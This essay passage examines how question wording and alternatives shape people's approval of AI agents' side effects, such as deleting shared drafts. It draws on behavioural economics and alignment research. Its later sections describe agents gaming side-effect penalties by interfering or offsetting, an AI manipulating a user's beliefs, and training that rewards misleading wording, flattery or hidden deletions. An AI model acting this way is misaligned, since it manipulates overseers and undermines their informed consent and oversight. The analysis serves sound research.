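In Yan's experiment, people could answer only yes or no when asked whether the assistant could delete an old timesheet. Those who refused might have wanted the file left where it was, or might have objected only to destroying it. Some who approved might have preferred to archive it if that had been an option.

A choice set can affect an answer in three ways. It can make some features easier to judge, include an option that changes which of the others people choose, or set the baseline for comparison.

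### Judging one option or two

Hsee (1996), a researcher at the University of Chicago, asked people to price second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some people saw both, and others saw only one. The online essay collection Read the Sequences gives the average prices.

| Dictionary | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
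| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a fault. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many such reversals and explained them with the *evaluability hypothesis*, under which a feature counts for less when it is hard to judge by itself. According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, people who see one option compare it with whatever comes to mind as average for its kind, while people who see two mostly compare them with each other.

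This is partly reasonable, because someone who sees both dictionaries learns that 20,000 entries is a lot. The dinnerware result in Hsee (1998) is harder to defend. People who saw only one set valued 24 intact pieces more than the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, even though a buyer could throw the broken pieces away. The preference reversed when people saw the two sets together.

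Two cleanups of the shared drive could produce the same pattern. One frees 40 gigabytes and loses ten drafts, and the other frees 20 gigabytes and loses none. A team member who hears only about the first may not know whether 40 gigabytes is much, but she knows she dislikes losing drafts. If she also hears about the second, she can see that the first frees twice the space, and she may object less. Showing her the archive option instead would probably have the opposite effect, because it makes the deletion look unnecessary. So an engineer can't assume that offering more alternatives will increase or reduce objections.

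Comparing options may not improve people's judgment. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) repeats an example collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People tend to favor the second when they judge each candidate alone, but the first when they judge both together. The comparison makes the number of jobs meaningful, but it may also distract voters from a fact about the candidate's character. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people can give too much weight to a difference they will never notice, because they compare options when they choose but usually live with only one afterwards. A team choosing between two archives might care a great deal that one opens files in two minutes and the other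 in four, then forget about it within a week.

### Adding an option that few people want

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. Another group could also choose a second, less attractive pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share who took the elegant pen rose to 46%. This is the *attraction effect*, in which an option gains support because people are also offered a clearly worse version of it. If people ranked the options and picked the best, adding an option could reduce support for the others but never increase it.

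The *compromise effect* is a tendency to prefer the middle option. In one experiment, people split evenly between cameras priced at about $170 and $240. When the choice also included a third camera at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive.

An agent could produce either effect by accident. If it offers to delete the drafts, move them to an archive that opens in minutes, or move them to an equally priced archive that takes a day to open, the slow archive may make the fast one more popular. If it offers to delete the drafts, archive them, or buy a bigger drive, archiving becomes the moderate choice.

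Evidence for the attraction effect is mixed. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it appeared when numbers described the options but mostly vanished when people saw pictures or tried the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found reliable effects in only 11 of 91 attempts. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who had discovered the effect, replied that it occurs only if people notice that one option is worse than another and don't already have a strong preference. When Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett later tested it with films, which people tend to have opinions about, they found no effect. Evidence for the compromise effect is stronger. A 2016 meta-analysis by Nico Neumann, Ulf Böckenholt and Ashish Sinha found it on average, though its size depended on the products and how researchers ran the study.

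Agents describe options with numbers, such as counts of files, gigabytes or minutes, and their users often have no firm preference. The attraction effect has been easiest to find under these conditions, although nobody seems to have tested it on side effects. Huber and his colleagues' reply also fits the construction view, since a person who already knows what she wants doesn't need the extra option to guide her choice.

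### Paying to prevent a loss, or taking payment to accept it

Every question about price has a baseline. In "What would you pay to save the drafts?" the baseline is losing them, and in "What would we have to pay you to give them up?" it is having them. Economists call the answers *willingness to pay* and *willingness to accept*, and willingness to accept is usually much higher.

John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people demanded about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt reviewed 76 studies in 2014 and found a ratio of 3.28. Much of the difference comes from the type of average. Horowitz and McConnell used the ordinary mean, which a few very large ratios can raise, while Tunçel and Hammitt used the geometric mean. For ratios of 1, 2 and 32, the ordinary mean is 11.7 and the geometric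 mean is 4. Both reviews found larger gaps for environmental goods than for everyday products.

A gap this size could determine whether an agent deletes or archives the drafts. If a team member would spend 10 minutes to save them, and the ratio of 3.28 carried over from money to time, she would want about 33 minutes in return for giving them up. Suppose archiving them would make her wait 20 minutes over the year. An agent that had asked how long she would spend to save the drafts would delete them, while one that had asked how much time she would want in return for giving them up would archive them.

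Loss aversion and the status quo effect could both contribute to the gap, but people may also have good reasons for it. They can demand any amount, but can pay only what they have. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard economic theory allows a large gap when a good has no close substitute, because money can't easily make up for its loss. A 1994 experiment by Jason Shogren and his colleagues supported this. With repeated trading, the gap closed for chocolate bars and mugs but not for a reduction in the risk of food poisoning, which people couldn't buy elsewhere. On this account, mentioning the archive should narrow the gap for the drafts, because archiving them is a close substitute for keeping them on the drive.

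### Oil ponds and dead birds

The largest body of research on what people will give up to avoid an unwanted by-product comes from environmental economics. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, lawyers and officials had to value the damage to a coast that most Americans would never visit. In one method, *contingent valuation*, researchers describe a plan to prevent some damage and ask people whether, or how much, they would pay for it.

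William Desvousges and his colleagues, with funding from Exxon, tested the method by asking people what they would pay to save migrating birds that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. The researchers told one group that covering the ponds with nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average, the groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88. That comes to 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

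Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people respond to a mental picture of a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, which is the same however many birds there are. Hsee's work offers a related explanation. Each person heard only one number, and 20,000 birds, like 20,000 dictionary entries, are hard to judge without another number for comparison. Under either explanation, these figures count against the measurement view if they are typical, because a price that hardly changes when the damage grows a hundredfold can't measure how much people mind the damage.

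Defenders of the method objected to the test. Hanemann pointed out that the researchers had recruited people in shopping malls and described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Anyone who paid attention to the percentages instead of the counts would have seen three small numbers. Richard Carson reviewed other surveys in 1997 and found that, in most of those that tested whether the amount of a good mattered, people placed higher values on larger amounts.

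In 1993 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that was writing rules for damage claims, published advice from a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel included Howard Schuman, who had repeated Rugg's experiment on forbidding and allowing. It judged that good surveys could give courts a starting point. It advised interviewers to forcefully remind people of substitutes just before asking for a value. Substitutes could include similar undamaged places or the future recovery of the damaged place. The panel also preferred asking what people would pay to asking what they would accept, because the answers would be lower. The economist Jack Knetsch has argued that the right measure of a loss is the amount people would accept as compensation.

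The advice about substitutes is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. In 1991, John Whitehead and Glenn Blomquist found that information about other wetlands affected how much people would pay to protect one in Kentucky. In 1994, John Loomis and his colleagues asked people in Oregon about protecting old forests from fire and found that reminders of substitutes and household budgets made no significant difference. A general reminder may do little when people already know that other forests exist. The archive is different because some of the team may not know it is an option.

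Carson and his colleagues surveyed Americans about preventing another spill like the *Exxon Valdez* and found that the median household would pay $31. When they repeated the survey with new people two years later, the results were almost the same. This is good evidence that people weren't answering at random, though both groups could also have formed the same answer on the spot because they saw the same wording and alternatives.

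Critics have since asked for more than the scope test, which checks only whether people would pay more to protect more birds. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman proposed an *adding-up test*, in which one group says what it would pay for the first part of a programme, another says what it would pay for the second part if the first were going to happen anyway, and a third says what it would pay for the whole. The amounts for the two parts should add up to the amount for the whole, apart from small effects of having less money left. In 2015, Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train applied this test to a water quality survey that had passed the scope test, and found that the parts added up to about three times the whole.

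An AI agent that asks about one folder at a time could make the same mistake. If it asks six separate questions about 50 drafts each, the team's objections might add up to far more than its objection to losing all 300. With yes-or-no questions, the team might instead object too little, if each loss looks too small to refuse. Asking about the whole cleanup avoids both problems, but 300 is another number that is hard to judge alone.

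### The baseline in an impact measure

Engineers have tried to avoid some of these questions by giving an agent a general penalty for changing its surroundings. The penalty still needs a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract it from the reward for the task at each step:

total reward = task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

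Here *d* measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how heavily to penalize that deviation. A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, so an agent can break eggs to make an omelette but shouldn't break a vase to save a few steps.

The shared drive example shows how much the baseline matters. Let *d* count the files that exist in the baseline but are now gone for good. The drive starts with 10,000 files, and the agent deletes the 300 drafts at noon. That afternoon, a colleague permanently deletes 40 of her own photos, and an old retention rule runs that would have deleted 100 of the 300 drafts if they were still there. Her deletions and the rule's run would both have happened without the agent. By evening, the drive holds 9,660 files.

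| Baseline | Files in the baseline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state (the drive that morning) | 10,000 | 340 |
| Inaction (the drive that evening if the agent had done nothing all day) | 9,860 | 200 |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for the photos its colleague deletes. An agent could lower that penalty by locking the photos so that she couldn't delete them. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. They tested for it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents with a starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt under two of the three deviation measures tested, because the customer's eating it would have been an irreversible change.

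The inaction baseline doesn't have this problem, but it can reward *offsetting*, in which the agent reverses the good it has done. In another simulation, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent rewarded for rescuing the 100 expiring drafts might copy them somewhere safe and later delete the copies.

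Krakovna and colleagues recommend a third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment only. To catch delayed effects, the agent projects both situations forward and gives less weight to later moments. On the drive, the 200 drafts that would have survived count in full. The other 100 count only for the hours in which they would still have existed, so the penalty is

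200 + 100 × (1 − γ<sup>*K*</sup>)

where γ is the weight that carries over from one moment to the next and *K* is the number of moments until the retention rule runs. If γ<sup>*K*</sup> is 0.5, the penalty is 250. This baseline avoided both interference and offsetting in the simulations, which were small grids with few possible states.

However, doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline for comparison. The researchers give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as harm.

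The way the penalty measures deviation also matters. One older method checks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, so it gives the maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, ignoring scale as in the bird problem. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, *relative reachability*, averages the loss of access over all the states the agent could otherwise have reached, so the penalty grows with the damage. The basic version weights every state equally, though people value some far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, and the people who give it will have their own baselines.

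### Asking what happens if nobody builds it

Some surveys about AI ask people to consider the alternative. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 295 Americans each choose a possible use of AI, such as medical research or translation. Participants described and rated the benefits and harms of developing it, then the harms and benefits of not developing it, and finally decided whether anyone should develop it. 83% of the final answers were yes.

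Ratings of what would happen without the technology predicted the answer better than ratings of what would happen with it. The coefficient was 0.27 for the harms of not developing it and −0.20 for the benefits of not developing it, compared with 0.16 for the benefits of developing it. The coefficients for harm from misuse and from failure were −0.08 and −0.12, and neither was statistically significant.

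This result is easy to overinterpret. The difference between 0.27 and 0.16 could be chance, since it is well within its 95% margin of error (about 0.19 if the two estimates are treated as independent). Everybody considered both scenarios, so the study can't show what people would have said without the second one. People also considered the harms and benefits of not developing the technology just before giving their verdict, so those thoughts were freshest. The final question, as printed in the paper, also mentioned "the harms of it not being developed" but not the corresponding benefits. Someone who already likes a technology will probably also rate its absence as more harmful.

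*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up that provides a more direct test. Its 197 participants each judged five of ten uses of AI and said what would change their mind. About 84% of answers favoured developing the personal uses, such as a nutrition planner, compared with 59% for AI in professional roles. Only 38% favoured an AI teacher for primary schools. Some of the conditions people gave amounted to options the survey hadn't offered. For example, one person would accept an AI that handled applications for government support if it only screened them and didn't make the decisions.

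In a second survey, reported in the paper's appendix, about 200 people each considered a single use. They gave a verdict before and after working through the harms and benefits of developing it and of not developing it. Mun and colleagues saw "almost no effect". Support fell significantly for one use, a lifestyle coach, but only 20 people judged it, and the drop was equivalent to four of them switching from yes to no. With ten uses and several measures for each, one or two such results could easily occur by chance.

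This counts against the idea that people object to AI only because they forget what they would lose without it. It's weaker evidence about alternatives in general, because people who have just said yes may want to stay consistent, and arguments in both directions can cancel out. The exercise also gave them no new options, since anyone asked whether to build something already knows they could choose not to. Some of the team, by contrast, would not already know about the archive.

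### Changing the surroundings instead

The alternatives so far have all been things the agent could do differently, but sometimes the user could change the surroundings instead. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, give the example of covering a rug with a protective sheet so that a robot can push a box across without dirtying the rug. They surveyed people about this approach and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two settings: a household robot that sprays water on the wall as it cleans the floor, and a self-driving car that gives its passengers a rough ride.

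| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% | 88% (bumps from potholes), 57% (hard braking) |
| Would make the change | 74% (protective sheet) | 93% (pothole sensor) |
| Would pay for it, among those who would make the change | 64% (at $10) | 62% (at $50) |

At least 51% of the people asked about the robot must have said that they would tolerate the water but would also put up a sheet to stop it. An agent that asked them only whether they could tolerate a wet wall would record no objection and keep spraying. About 48% of everyone asked said they would pay $10 for the sheet, which suggests that many of those who would tolerate the water did mind it, though people agree to spend hypothetical money more easily than real money.

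The survey can't show whether learning about the sheet made people less tolerant of the water. In their earlier overview, Saisubramanian and colleagues noted that users may accept a side effect once they realise it is unavoidable. If that's right, people should become less tolerant when they learn of an easy way to avoid it. Researchers could test this by asking one random group about the water alone and another about the water and the sheet.

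The same test would work for most approval requests. The minimax-regret algorithm, for example, compares several routes to decide what to ask, but its question to the user mentions only the boxes the robot would move, and leaves out that the robot could walk around them in a few more seconds. The team with the full drive might also want to know how much a bigger one would cost.

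## Which answer should an AI system act on?

Whatever alternatives the agent offers, it must eventually delete the drafts or leave them alone. Choosing is hard when the same person objects to one description of the deletion and accepts another.

Suppose 200 employees at a company each oversee a copy of the agent on a separate drive, and each drive holds 10,000 files, including 300 old drafts. The table uses invented numbers to show how the employees would answer each question if the other question did not influence them.

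| "Delete 300 old drafts" | "Keep 97% of the files" | Overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Object | 40 |
| Object | Accept | 80 |
| Accept | Object | 0 |
| Accept | Accept | 80 |

An agent that asked only the first question would get 120 objections, and one that asked only the second would get 40. So if each copy acts on the one answer it gets, the wording determines what happens on 80 of the drives. Going by the majority of a person's answers doesn't help much, because those 80 people objected to one question and not the other. Anyone who wanted their drafts gone could try to break the tie with a third question, such as "The agent will leave 9,700 files untouched. Do you object?"

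### Choices that never reverse

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a stricter rule. One option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other, under any frame, when both are available. By this test, keeping the drafts is better for the 40 people who object both times, and deleting them is better for the 80 who accept both times. For the remaining 80, neither option counts as better.

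The rule is attractive partly because it never overrules a choice: no option counts as better than one the person would sometimes pick over it. It also can't lead the agent in a circle. Someone might choose archiving her drafts over keeping them on the drive, keeping them over deleting them, and deleting them over archiving them. But if she picks archiving when she sees all three options, deleting no longer counts as better than archiving, which breaks the circle.

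Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule that respects choice in this way can decide more cases, so a different formula won't settle the 80 undecided ones unless somebody disregards one of each person's answers. Adding frames can't settle more cases and may unsettle some, because each new question is another chance for a choice to reverse. Timing raises the same problem. If a person refuses on Monday and would agree on Friday, some will say that she saw the matter more clearly from a distance and others that she had to experience it first, and her choices alone can't show who is right.

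They allow an answer to be thrown out only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer that these visitors wanted to be hit. Similarly, some of the 80 may have thought the 97% included the drafts. A follow-up question, such as "How many of the drafts will be left?", would identify them. If 30 people got it wrong, their acceptance would no longer count, and the agent should keep their drafts.

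Kahneman's theatre-goers seemed to know which version of their problem to trust, so one option is to show the other 50 both of their answers and ask which one they stand by. But as Bernheim and Rangel point out, this is one more choice under one more frame. If it conflicts with the earlier answers, we would need a further question to decide whether it should override them, and there is no natural place to stop.

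### People whom the wording doesn't sway

The agent usually has only one answer from each person, so it can't tell who would have answered differently if the wording or timing had changed. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn about the people whose answers would stay the same without identifying them.

Suppose a random half of the overseers hear "delete" and the rest hear "keep 97%". If the halves match, 60 of the first 100 object and 20 of the second 100 do. Assume that the wording never pulls anybody the other way, so that nobody objects only to "keep 97%". Then the 40 people who accepted "delete" would have accepted the milder wording too, and the 20 who objected to "keep 97%" would also have objected to "delete". So about 40% of all overseers accept either way and 20% object either way. Among consistent people, the share who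 object is

*K* / (*K* + 1 − *D*) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3

where *K* and *D* are the shares who object under "keep" and "delete". This matches the full table, in which 40 of the 120 consistent overseers object.

If the wording shifts a few people's answers in the opposite direction, the formula gives a result too close to one half. For example, the same totals could come from 20 people who object both times, 100 who object only to "delete", 20 who object only to "keep 97%" and 60 who accept both times. A quarter of the consistent people (20 of the 80) would then object, but the formula would still give a third.

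Assuming that consistent answers reveal what people want is a more serious problem for oversight, because an overseer who approves everything without reading it is also consistent. If 20 of the 80 people who accepted both times approved without reading, then 40 of the 100 consistent people who did read the question objected, rather than 40 of 120. Planting requests that ought to be refused could help identify the people who aren't reading.

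A researcher needs a further assumption to say anything definite about the 80 people whom the wording sways. The simplest is that being swayed has nothing to do with what a person prefers. A third of the swayed people would then really object, bringing the total to about 67 of the 200 overseers. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 40 to 120.

Goldin and Reck found evidence against this assumption at an American company that had changed its pension plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49% did, and when the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 86% stayed in. By the same arithmetic, 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those wanted to enrol. But in groups with more consistent employees, a larger share of the consistent ones wanted to enrol, so consistency and preference were related. If swayed employees had the same preferences as consistent ones of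 the same age, sex, race and pay, 71% of them wanted to enrol. Under another model, in which people accept the default when the choice matters little to them, the figure was 56%.

The assumption may also be wrong for side effects. Hippler and Schwarz thought that indifferent people caused the gap between "forbid" and "allow", and the inconsistent raters in the PluriHarms data found requests less harmful than the other raters did. So fewer than a third of the swayed overseers may really object.

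Researchers could investigate this by changing how easily the wording sways people without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest varying time pressure as one way to do this. Suppose that overseers get more time to answer, and objections to "delete" fall from 60% to 48% while objections to "keep 97%" rise from 20% to 24%. The share of people who give the same answer under both wordings then grows from 60% to 76%. Objectors account for 4 of those 16 added points, so a quarter of the people who became consistent with more time object to the deletion. This assumes that time helps people express a preference they already had. In Zaller and Feldman's model, more thought could instead widen the gap between the wordings.

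### When one objection should stop the agent

Even a rough estimate is useful, because the agent doesn't need to be certain that a person minds. Let *p* be the probability that she really does. Deleting her drafts when she minds costs *L*, and leaving them when she doesn't costs *B*. The agent should stop if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose that wrongly permitting a deletion wastes nine hours on average, and wrongly blocking one wastes an hour because someone has to clear space by hand. The agent should then stop if the chance that the overseer really objects is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. An estimated quarter of people whose answer changes with the wording really object. An overseer who objects to "delete" but accepts "keep 97%" therefore has a 25% chance of really objecting, so the agent should stop after a single objection.

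Suppose instead that the agent moves the drafts to a bin and empties it after 30 days. Of the people who mind, nine in ten notice in time and spend 15 minutes getting the drafts back. The rest lose nine hours. The average loss from a wrongly permitted deletion is now 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 9, or about 1.1 hours, so the threshold rises to 47%. The same overseer's single objection is no longer enough. If everybody noticed in time, the threshold would be 80%. Reversibility depends on whether people find out in time as well as on whether the files still exist.

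The next table compares four rules by the total hours lost across the 200 drives, assuming that consistent people mean what they say and that 20 of the 80 swayed people really mind.

| Rule | Deleted for good | Moved to a 30-day bin |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "keep 97%" and act on the answer | 180 | 23 |
| Stop if the person objects under either wording | 60 | 60 |
| Delete everywhere, because most consistent people accept | 540 | 68 |
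| Never delete | 140 | 140 |

Stopping at any objection is the best of the four options when the deletion is permanent, but not when the agent moves the drafts to a bin. The third row shows why an estimate for the whole population shouldn't be used to decide for each person. Most consistent overseers accept the deletion, but a company that acted on this would destroy the drafts of 40 people who objected under both wordings.

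In this example, an agent could get the same result as the second rule by asking only about "delete", because nobody objects only to the other wording. An engineer who picks a wording is in effect picking a threshold. If some people objected only to the other wording, the agent would have to ask about both.

The rule of stopping at any objection gets worse the more questions the agent asks. Someone who doesn't mind the deletion but clicks the wrong button 5% of the time has a 40% chance of objecting at least once in ten questions. The cost rule handles this as long as *p* reflects how many times the agent asked.

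People seem to adjust their own caution to the stakes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. But asking people for the costs in the formula brings back the problem of wording. An overseer might be willing to spend nine hours to save her drafts. If she would want 3.28 times as much to give them up, as the average gap in studies of prices suggests, the threshold for permanent deletion drops from 10% to about 3%.

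### Is there an informed answer to find?

The cost rule assumes that a swayed person either minds or doesn't, and that the agent can't tell which. Many behavioural economists would try to find out. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and ask what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control. Under this approach, called *preference purification*, the agent should act on the answer the overseer would give under those conditions.

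In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that there may be no such answer. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and a SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but facts and logic may not settle how he should weigh health against pleasure. If he can't rank the two by reasoning, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does.

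They conclude that purification relies on an *inner rational agent*, a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a shell of human psychology. Nobody has explained where this chooser's preferences would come from. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification as a way to measure welfare, accepts that sound reasoning may fail to rank every pair of options. (In a reply to him, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.)

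Infante and his co-authors do accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. An outside standard shows that those choices are wrong. They see no such standard for the price gap between owners and choosers in the mug experiment. The owners' price may be too high or the choosers' too low, but the experiment can't show which.

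Later writers have tried to rescue purification or to show that it can't work. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification's critics have the wrong kind of rationality in mind. If being rational means having attitudes that fit together, rather than reasoning in a particular way, purification doesn't need an inner agent. But several sets of attitudes could each fit together, so this doesn't obviously tell an AI system which set to attribute to a person. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result based on four axioms and finds that the main choice is between assuming that what is good for a person doesn't depend on context and treating her as the authority on what is good for her.

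Both sides are probably right about some of the 80 swayed overseers. One who thought that the 97% included her drafts resembles the customer with the confusing tariff, and the agent should correct her mistake and ask again. Another may know exactly which drafts would be deleted and still answer differently depending on the wording. An agent that announced her "true" preference would be making the decision itself and attributing it to her. It would do better to admit that her answers don't settle the matter and choose the option she can most easily undo. The cost rule can still help if *p* stands for the chance that she will regret the deletion, since she could regret it without having had a settled objection.

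### Refused before, accepted afterwards

An overseer might refuse on Monday to let an agent delete her drafts, then say on Friday, after the agent has deleted them anyway, that she doesn't mind. If her later answer could justify the deletion, an agent would have a reason to ignore a refusal whenever it expected the person not to mind afterward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. They write θ for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how she judges an outcome, and allow the AI's actions to change it. The value of a series of actions is then

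Σ<sub>t</sub> *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>)

where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the situation at time *t*, *a*<sub>t</sub> is what the AI does, and *R*<sub>θ</sub> is how good the result seems to someone in state θ. The formula doesn't say whether θ should be the person's state of mind at the start, at each moment or at the end.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first dose and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates each further dose +100. If the system counts his rating at each moment, two doses add up to 0 and three to +100, so a system that plans three steps ahead will convert him. If it counts only his judgment at the end, a single dose is enough. Carroll and colleagues call judging by the final state "carte blanche" for influence.

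Always acting on the first answer has its own problems. If Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him believing them, even if he later begins to doubt them. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life, so a system that served his original ambition would make him miserable.

They also propose a cautious rule. The system may act only if, in every state of mind the person could reach, they would judge the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's test, except that the system does nothing when those judgments conflict. The rule allows teaching or therapy that a person would welcome both before and after, but rules out a deletion she refuses beforehand, even if she is content with it later. The drawback is that the system may do nothing in many cases, including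 Bob's.

For the drafts, the agent should act on Monday's refusal. The overseer may have known that she would get used to the loss. If so, she had already taken her later calm into account when she refused. If she instead refused because she feared that the drafts included a contract, and then learned that they didn't, the agent could reasonably ask again next month and include that fact in the question. But it would still have acted without permission the first time.

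Some people can't judge a change until they have lived with it. Stockholm gave voters that chance by trying out its congestion charge before the referendum. An agent could similarly ask permission to move the drafts to a bin for a month, then ask again before it empties the bin. If nobody answers the second question, it should put the drafts back, because people tend to stick with whatever is already in place (the status quo effect).

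### Who writes the question

In the example with 200 overseers, an agent that writes "keep 97% of the files" gets 160 approvals, and one that writes "delete 300 old drafts" gets 80. Training that rewards approval will tend to favour the first wording, even if nobody intends to mislead.

Carroll and colleagues see the same incentive in RLHF. Raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them, so training can encourage a model to win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information. Their small, invented examples prove that this can happen but don't measure how often it does.

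Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that engineers can't easily predict how a new wording will affect people's answers. But over thousands of requests, training can reinforce whatever phrases happened to lead people to say yes, even if no one knows why they worked.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat every attempt to elicit a preference as an intervention that helps form it. They want developers to measure and limit this influence, since no design avoids it entirely. Their paper proposes this approach but doesn't test a method. A split-ballot experiment could provide one measure. If the agent's own wording gets far more approvals than a plain statement of the same facts, developers should stop the agent from using that wording.

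### Taking the wording out of the agent's hands

The simplest remedy is a fixed template. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Some proposals offer set options, such as "Always", "Once" and "Never", while six let users write rules in their own words. Set options are easy to compare, but they can't express a condition like "unless Maria wrote it". *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a program that predicts what a user will permit. The program first gives each request a standard label, so the wording no longer affects the prediction. An agent could still gain by getting a deletion labelled "tidying", so something other than the agent should assign the label.

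A template stops the agent from adjusting its words to each request, but any bias in the template affects everybody in the same direction. *Randomising the frame* exposes that bias and provides the data for Goldin and Reck's method. It does little for an individual overseer whose answer depends on the wording, because chance decides which of her two answers counts. It can also distort a collective decision. If half of the 200 overseers hear each wording, 60% accept the deletion, compared with 67% of the consistent overseers. A company that required 65% approval would therefore reject a plan that has enough support among consistent overseers. Goldin and Reck make the same point about referendums that need more than a simple majority.

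A *neutral author* would remove the incentive to mislead. For example, a separate program could write the request from the command that the agent is about to run. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested this in *Approve What, Exactly?* with 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 98% of harmful requests, up from 30%, but also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked similar. The experiment involved no people, and it tested descriptions that left out or misstated facts, whereas "delete 300" and "keep 97%" are both true. A neutral author would still have to choose between them or, better, state both.

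*Asking the same person under both wordings* is the only one of these remedies that can show whether the wording affects her answer. But Goldin and Reck warn that her first answer may influence her second, and asking twice as many questions will bring on approval fatigue sooner. It makes sense to save the second question for permanent changes and for cases where engineers don't know which wording draws more objections.

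*Asking both before and after* lets the first answer decide whether the agent may act, while the second helps to estimate *p* for similar future requests. If a quarter of the people who approved a deletion later regret it, the agent should be slower to act on the next approval. However, only deletions that went ahead can be reviewed later, so the reviews don't reveal mistaken refusals. To find those, somebody would have to ask the people who refused whether they now wish they had agreed. Training that rewards good reviews can also reward the agent for hiding a deletion as much as for choosing one that people welcome. Someone other than the agent should therefore choose which deletions to review and describe what was deleted.
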